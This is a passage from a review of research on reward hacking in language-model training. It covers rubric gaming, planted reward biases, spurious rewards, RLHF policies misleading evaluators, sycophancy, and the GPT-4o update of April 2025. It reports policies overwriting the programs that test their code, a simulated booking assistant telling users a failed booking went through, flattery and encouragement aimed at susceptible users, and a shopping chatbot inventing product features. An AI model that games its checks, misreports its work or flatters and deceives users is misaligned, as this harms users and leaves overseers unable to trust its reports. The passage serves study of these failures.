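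The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same rise as the small policy.

A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy was learning to fool the verifier. Once a policy meets the criteria it can genuinely meet, fewer deserved credits remain. A borderline criterion can also count as newly credited several times if the verifier's verdict keeps changing. HealthBench scores are better evidence because they come from physicians' criteria and a different judge. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its own verifier's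 scores kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Training with GPT-4o-mini therefore led to overoptimisation, although the policy still finished well above its starting point on this test.

The steady 15–28% with GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret, because some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also notes that a fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap between two judges' scores during training. By that standard, there is strong evidence that the policies exploited GPT-4o-mini but much less evidence that they exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

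The undeserved credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size. To illustrate them, suppose a criterion requires the message to apologise and state the new arrival time:

- Partial credit (36%): the message apologises but gives no time, and the verifier accepts it anyway.
- Inferred content (35%): the message says when the train leaves and how long it takes, and the verifier treats the arrival time as stated.
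- Loose matching (29%): the message gives some other time, and the verifier accepts it because it is on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of undeserved credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models, and those proportions barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would presumably prevent many of the partial credits. The other two types depend more on how strictly the verifier reads.

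Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The gap between the two log-probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In each run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. GPT-4o-mini's scores did not indicate when to stop training.

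In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1 when the model could see the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so much of what it had to learn was which criteria a rubric was likely to include.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A more accurate verifier doesn't help with anything the rubric leaves out. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel judges compared its final answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

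| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. The share rose most for criteria on including safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. This resembles the theoretical result that optimising the attributes a proxy measures can use up others it omits, which here include the reader's time. It is also much easier to list what a good answer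 should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

Here an overall judgement caught what the explicit criteria had missed, which is evidence against criteria always being the better signal. However, the judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions. They had to score five named qualities (including concision), count false claims, and mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A busy crowdworker giving a quick thumbs up or down might well have preferred the longer answer.

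Some of the drop in factual correctness is also due to longer answers. The judges' scale depended on the number of errors, so an answer with twice as many claims would score lower even if the same share of them were true. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). Extra false claims in medical advice can still do harm.

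More accurate verification reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall scores GPT-5.4 gave without the rubric fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures come from one training run per condition, and no people compared the answers.

On HealthBench prompts, the medical policy's overall score fell by only 0.24 points. One likely reason is that its answers grew less on these prompts, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors, but the rubrics can't explain the small drop because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them.

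Researchers have begun to propose remedies for rubric gaming. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, and contrasts this with *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step so that the rubric keeps changing during training. Dropout makes a rubric harder to game, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's writers missed.

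### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or exactly when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature

They tested a bonus for each of four features: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bonus on two prompt sets, an instruction-following set and HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

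| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures how often the feature appeared in good answers compared with bad ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Exploitation began early when this was the case, probably because rewarding good answers also made the feature more common. In the two runs without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. The pattern is only suggestive, since there are six points, but it suggests that the biases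 hardest to avoid are those tied to real quality. Length is an obvious candidate, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

Exploiting the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. The score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, also fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the bonus.

Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, did not detect this. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The differences are small, but the overall judgement clearly didn't penalise a fault that lowered scores on the tests with explicit criteria. Each kind of evaluation can miss faults, and in the medical experiment the explicit criteria missed one that the overall judgement caught.

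### Judges that disagree

The effect of a rubric also depends on which judge applies it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst results was about as large as the improvement from training with the worst judge.

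Averaging two judges didn't solve the problem. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, and one trained on the average of the two judges' ratings scored 0.307. Liu and colleagues then ignored the answers on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of all answers, and the score rose to 0.347. It reached 0.364 when they used another pair of judges and also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain. An answer that one judge rates much higher than the other may exploit the first judge's bias. But ignoring such answers also discards cases where only one judge detected a real danger.

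The size of this gain is uncertain. On a smaller set of HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no answers ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored and 0.330 with 5% ignored. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% would hurt so much when ignoring 5% helps, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect. On GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

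The experiment also shows that an accurate judge doesn't prevent padding. GPT-OSS-120B, the accurate verifier in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, led to the longest answers here. After training with it, 97% of answers ran past 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini, a simple length penalty cut the average answer from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

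### Programs that accept wrong answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including rewards from programs. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the known answer. Tests of computer code mostly err by accepting incorrect code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

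Whether such an error harms training depends mostly on whether the policy can find it and repeat it. In one experiment the review covers, researchers altered an arithmetic checker so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger phrase worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Theory predicts this danger from particular wrong answers that always pass, rather than from random mistakes by the checker.

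Policies can also exploit a check without tampering with it. In a logic task, models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the program checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. In other experiments, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its code, and some policies learned to do that instead of solving the problem. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

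Even a formal proof checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem someone wanted solved. But a grading program's weaknesses are often easier to fix than a rater's biases. In one set of tasks for AI agents, improving the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without reducing the agents' success.

Models differ widely in how often they exploit such graders. Across 13 leading models, Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% on tasks where a script grades an agent's use of tools. These rates don't show what in training caused the behaviour. They also depend on how many exploits are detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases.

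### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Improvement after training on checkable answers doesn't prove that the checking caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard maths test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
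|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The useless rewards nearly always failed with Llama and OLMo models. They also did little on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on those problems.

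Shao and colleagues suggest that training made the model rely more on its existing habit of writing Python code in its answers without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with useless rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. At those accuracies, using code in every answer would raise the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The increased use of code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

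Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far an update can change a word's probability. The limit stops an update once it has changed the probability by more than, say, 20%. A word with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. Random increases therefore all take effect, while the limit blocks some of the decreases, so likely words tend to become likelier.

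*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation for the gains, which is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also suggests that the prompt format lowered the model's starting score, so some of the gain may have come from the model getting used to the format.

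Later work suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation on MATH-500 but not on a newer test, LiveMathBench, where scores improved only marginally. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which looks more like bringing out an existing ability than learning from the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards can improve performance without contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the tokens. The prompt alone apparently triggered useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

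Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability. This warning applies to much of the evidence on checkable rewards, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer than relying on before-and-after gains, but few such comparisons include a random reward to show how much the model would have improved anyway.

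### Reward during training and accuracy afterwards

Even when a checker is accurate, its reward can be a poor guide to what a policy has learned. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models on seven different selections of maths problems, using the same check of the final answer each time. The reward at the end of training had a correlation of −0.18 with accuracy on other tests across individual runs, and 0.03 across the averages for each selection.

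This doesn't mean that the policies were exploiting the checker. Each selection contained different problems, and a policy earns less on hard ones however much it learns from them, so the rewards aren't directly comparable. One selection ended with an average reward of 0.265 and the best results on two tests, while another reached 0.775 and did worse than a random selection on hard competition problems. Lower reward didn't always come with better results, since training on the full collection gave the lowest reward, 0.200, and the lowest accuracy on three of the five main tests. To find out whether reward predicts learning, researchers would have to score all the policies on the same problems.

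## Whether approved answers actually serve people

People usually rate an answer before they act on it. The user with the train question might give a thumbs up to an arrival time of 17:15 and learn only on the platform that it was wrong. Approval can also mislead when the user has the facts right, because people sometimes like advice that leaves them worse off. To detect either problem, researchers need a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on the rating.

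### Wrong answers that sound right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a policy to win approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

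They trained three policies with PPO. Two answered questions, one rewarded by a predictor trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other by one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests, because there were too few human judgements of programs to train a predictor. This test-based reward imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

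People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the answers came from before or after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
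|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Predictor trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training.

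The trained question-answering policies invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. They also argued consistently for wrong options, while the untrained policy sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming policy wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

The reward in the programming result was a checkable criterion, although the result is often taken as evidence against human ratings. The criterion failed because two easy tests cover very little of what makes a program correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing all the tests, correctness rose and evaluators approved far fewer wrong programs than they had after training on two tests.

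Researchers rewarded a question-answering policy only for picking the right option. It became more accurate, but its arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. A reader with no other way to check the answer might not benefit much from that extra accuracy.

The question-answering results also have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, which left 86 to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The predictors scored the arguments without any of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, because the predictors could reward it only for arguments that sounded correct.

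Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Arena votes using full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

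Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that withholding the passage from the predictor was realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. That is true of many raters, but it means the experiment shows only that training can teach a policy to persuade when its judge can't check the answer and the policy itself can't work it out. Developers can change both conditions, for instance by giving raters search engines, as in the Skywork experiment, and by giving the policy the full passage.

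### What programmers accepted and how fast they worked

Programming also allows a more direct measure of benefit, which is how long the work takes. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models, through either a chat window or an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed.

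The table covers the three model families that appeared as both chat and autocomplete. The times and helpfulness ratings combine the two, and the acceptance rates are for autocomplete only. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
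| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task and CodeLlama-7b saved them no time, yet people accepted fewer suggestions from the 34b model and rated it less helpful. This may be because its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, as many people complained, and because its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies.

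This is weak evidence that people prefer worse tools. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures. The clearest comparison is in chat, where people with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than people with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 3 to 39%) but copied code from about the same share of replies (27% against 29%). Approval seems not to have reflected a real difference in usefulness, which is a smaller failure than favoring the less useful model.

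Scores from automatic tests were a better guide. Models that did better on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, generally saved people more time, but the time savings were far from proportional to the scores. GPT-3.5's chat model scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's, but the people who used it were only about 8% faster than those who used CodeLlama's, a difference that could be zero. GPT-4o scored higher still, but didn't make people measurably faster than GPT-3.5 did. All of these models are long out of date, so the relationship between test scores and time saved matters more than the specific numbers.

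Mozannar and colleagues also found a better signal in the programmers' behaviour: whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out and then delete it, so whether they keep it is a better measure of its value than whether they accept it.

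### Advice that people like too much

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in 11 leading models and how it affects people. The models were given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

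In three experiments with 2,405 people, some participants received advice that endorsed their actions and others received advice that disapproved. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on a 7-point scale.

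| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of advice | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the three experiments, participants whose actions the advice had endorsed were about 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to make amends, which included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Participants also trusted the endorsing advice more.

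The preference for endorsement was modest. The confidence interval for quality in the live chat implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the endorsed group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. But because many people share the preference, a policy trained on their ratings can learn to flatter everyone.

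It is less clear how much harm the endorsement did. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some of the people the other chatbot criticised may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take attempts at neutral replies as approval, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Apart from the letters, they measured people's intentions rather than what they did afterwards.

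Ratings and effects also diverged in the experiment with labels. Participants rated the same replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. People who trusted the AI's advice less were just as susceptible to it.

No program can check whether someone owes an apology, but a judge could check whether a reply considers how the other person might see the situation, without deciding who was right. This criterion might help because Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They did not train a model on it, and a policy could probably learn to satisfy it with a token sentence.

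### Thumbs from users

Real conversations provide similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

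User-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. In some conversations, the model wrote personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some of these users later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given when the model wrote the message would not have reflected that regret.

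The comparison is observational, and only some users leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues also mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did next. People may sincerely want someone else to decide for them, in which case the high ratings wouldn't be a mistake. But a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response on a set of artificial prompts.

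These conversations don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from other models playing the users. In one scenario, the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

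In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users susceptible to such encouragement, the policy learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to detect, because average ratings mostly reflect the other 98%. The test was somewhat artificial, since each user's background description contained clues about how dependent or gullible they were. Real users may give fewer clues, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more of them.

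### Rating after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, once the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the chatbot can influence those expectations. The later question can still be as subjective as "how satisfied are you?", but the user no longer has to guess how things will turn out.

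Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) simulates them. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has a full description of each product, while the customer has to ask. The training loop works as follows:

1. A large language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
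2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.
3. The model playing the customer compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that won.

The standard method leaves out the second step. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so although the simulation can contain errors, the chatbot can't earn a higher reward by causing them.

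Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.8. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PPO. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

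| When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The first chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although at least 71% of them had bought something unsuitable. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of a 70-billion-parameter one, the benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

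Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test chatbots trained in either way. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided what, if anything, to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
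|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were indistinguishable, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. This is the strongest evidence so far that the timing of a judgement can matter more than its form, since participants answered the same subjective question both times.

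The study by Liang and colleagues is not evidence that subjective ratings are better than checkable criteria. Raters were told whether the product met a stated requirement, which a program could have checked. Liang and colleagues didn't compare hindsight ratings with a reward based on that check, which might have worked just as well. Hindsight ratings would be more valuable where nobody can write down in advance what counts as a good outcome. The judgements used in training also came from a language model, so the study shows that people benefited from the resulting chatbot, but not that their own hindsight ratings would train one equally well.

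Another limitation is that customers who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase would not be corrected unless the simulation also showed them what they had missed.

The theory behind the method also shows why it would be harder to apply to slow consequences. Suppose the benefit at each step lies within a range of width R, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the rater learns about the first N steps, the difference in value between two answers can still be wrong by up to

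γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 per day, this is 9 points with no further days revealed, 1.1 with 20 revealed and 0.05 with 50. A television's resolution is obvious on the first evening, so a short delay is enough. The effects of a diet or a quarrel take much longer to appear, and a simulator that has to predict them may just repeat common beliefs about what usually happens.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

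The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was already training its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

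Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

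OpenAI says that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a frank one, and the frank one earns 0.40 more reward. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy flatters in 0.03% of cases. If three changes each shift the reward by 0.15 in favour of flattery, one change raises that share to 0.7% and two raise it to 12%. All three raise it to 73%, so testing the changes one at a time would give little warning of their combined effect.

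This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI published no results for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, or whether the update would have been sycophantic without them. It also didn't reveal how the different rewards were weighted or what the primary signal was. If that signal was itself a predictor trained on people's overall choices, then a reward based on one kind of subjective judgement had been limiting the effect of another. The case is therefore poor evidence about subjective and objective rewards in general. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

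The case is better evidence about testing. OpenAI's trials with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the new reward trained the model to improve. A model that has learned to please users should do well in such a trial whether or not it has become more useful. The warning came from experienced testers' highly subjective impressions, while the automated evaluations did not detect the problem. An explicit test for sycophancy might have caught it, but someone first had to realise that sycophancy was worth testing for. OpenAI has since said that it will add such a test.

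### Whether the fault is in the weight or the timing

A natural response is that approval is still informative but developers have used it badly. OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A large predictor learned a good deal about correctness from StackExchange votes, perhaps because voters could often test the answers. On this view, developers should give approval less weight or collect it later.

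Reducing the weight would help if the other rewards penalise flattery, but they don't always. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user on many prompts, and the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had a related weakness. If the main reward also favours flattery, giving it more weight makes the problem worse.

Counting only thumbs-down ratings wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone told that they owe a friend an apology may well give one, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did rate such advice lower. A low rating can mean that the advice was bad or unwelcome. Developers could use low ratings to select conversations for more careful review instead of using them directly as a reward.

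The right weight for user ratings probably also depends on the subject. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula will usually find out within seconds whether it works, so a thumbs up is strong evidence that the answer worked. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for disempowerment concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health, where users can't easily check the advice. A single weight for all conversations would be too low for spreadsheet help, too high for relationship advice, or both.

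The case for changing when feedback is collected is stronger, because two of the studies measured the effect of doing so. Whether programmers kept a suggestion for a minute indicated its usefulness better than whether they accepted it, and shoppers' ratings became far more informative once the shoppers knew what they had bought. In both studies, however, the consequences quickly became obvious.

Bad advice can also prevent people from discovering that it was bad. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, that person may lose touch with the friend and still believe a year later that the friend was at fault. Their hindsight rating of the advice could be as high as their first one, because they never learned what an apology would have done. The friend, who isn't asked, might rate the advice very differently.
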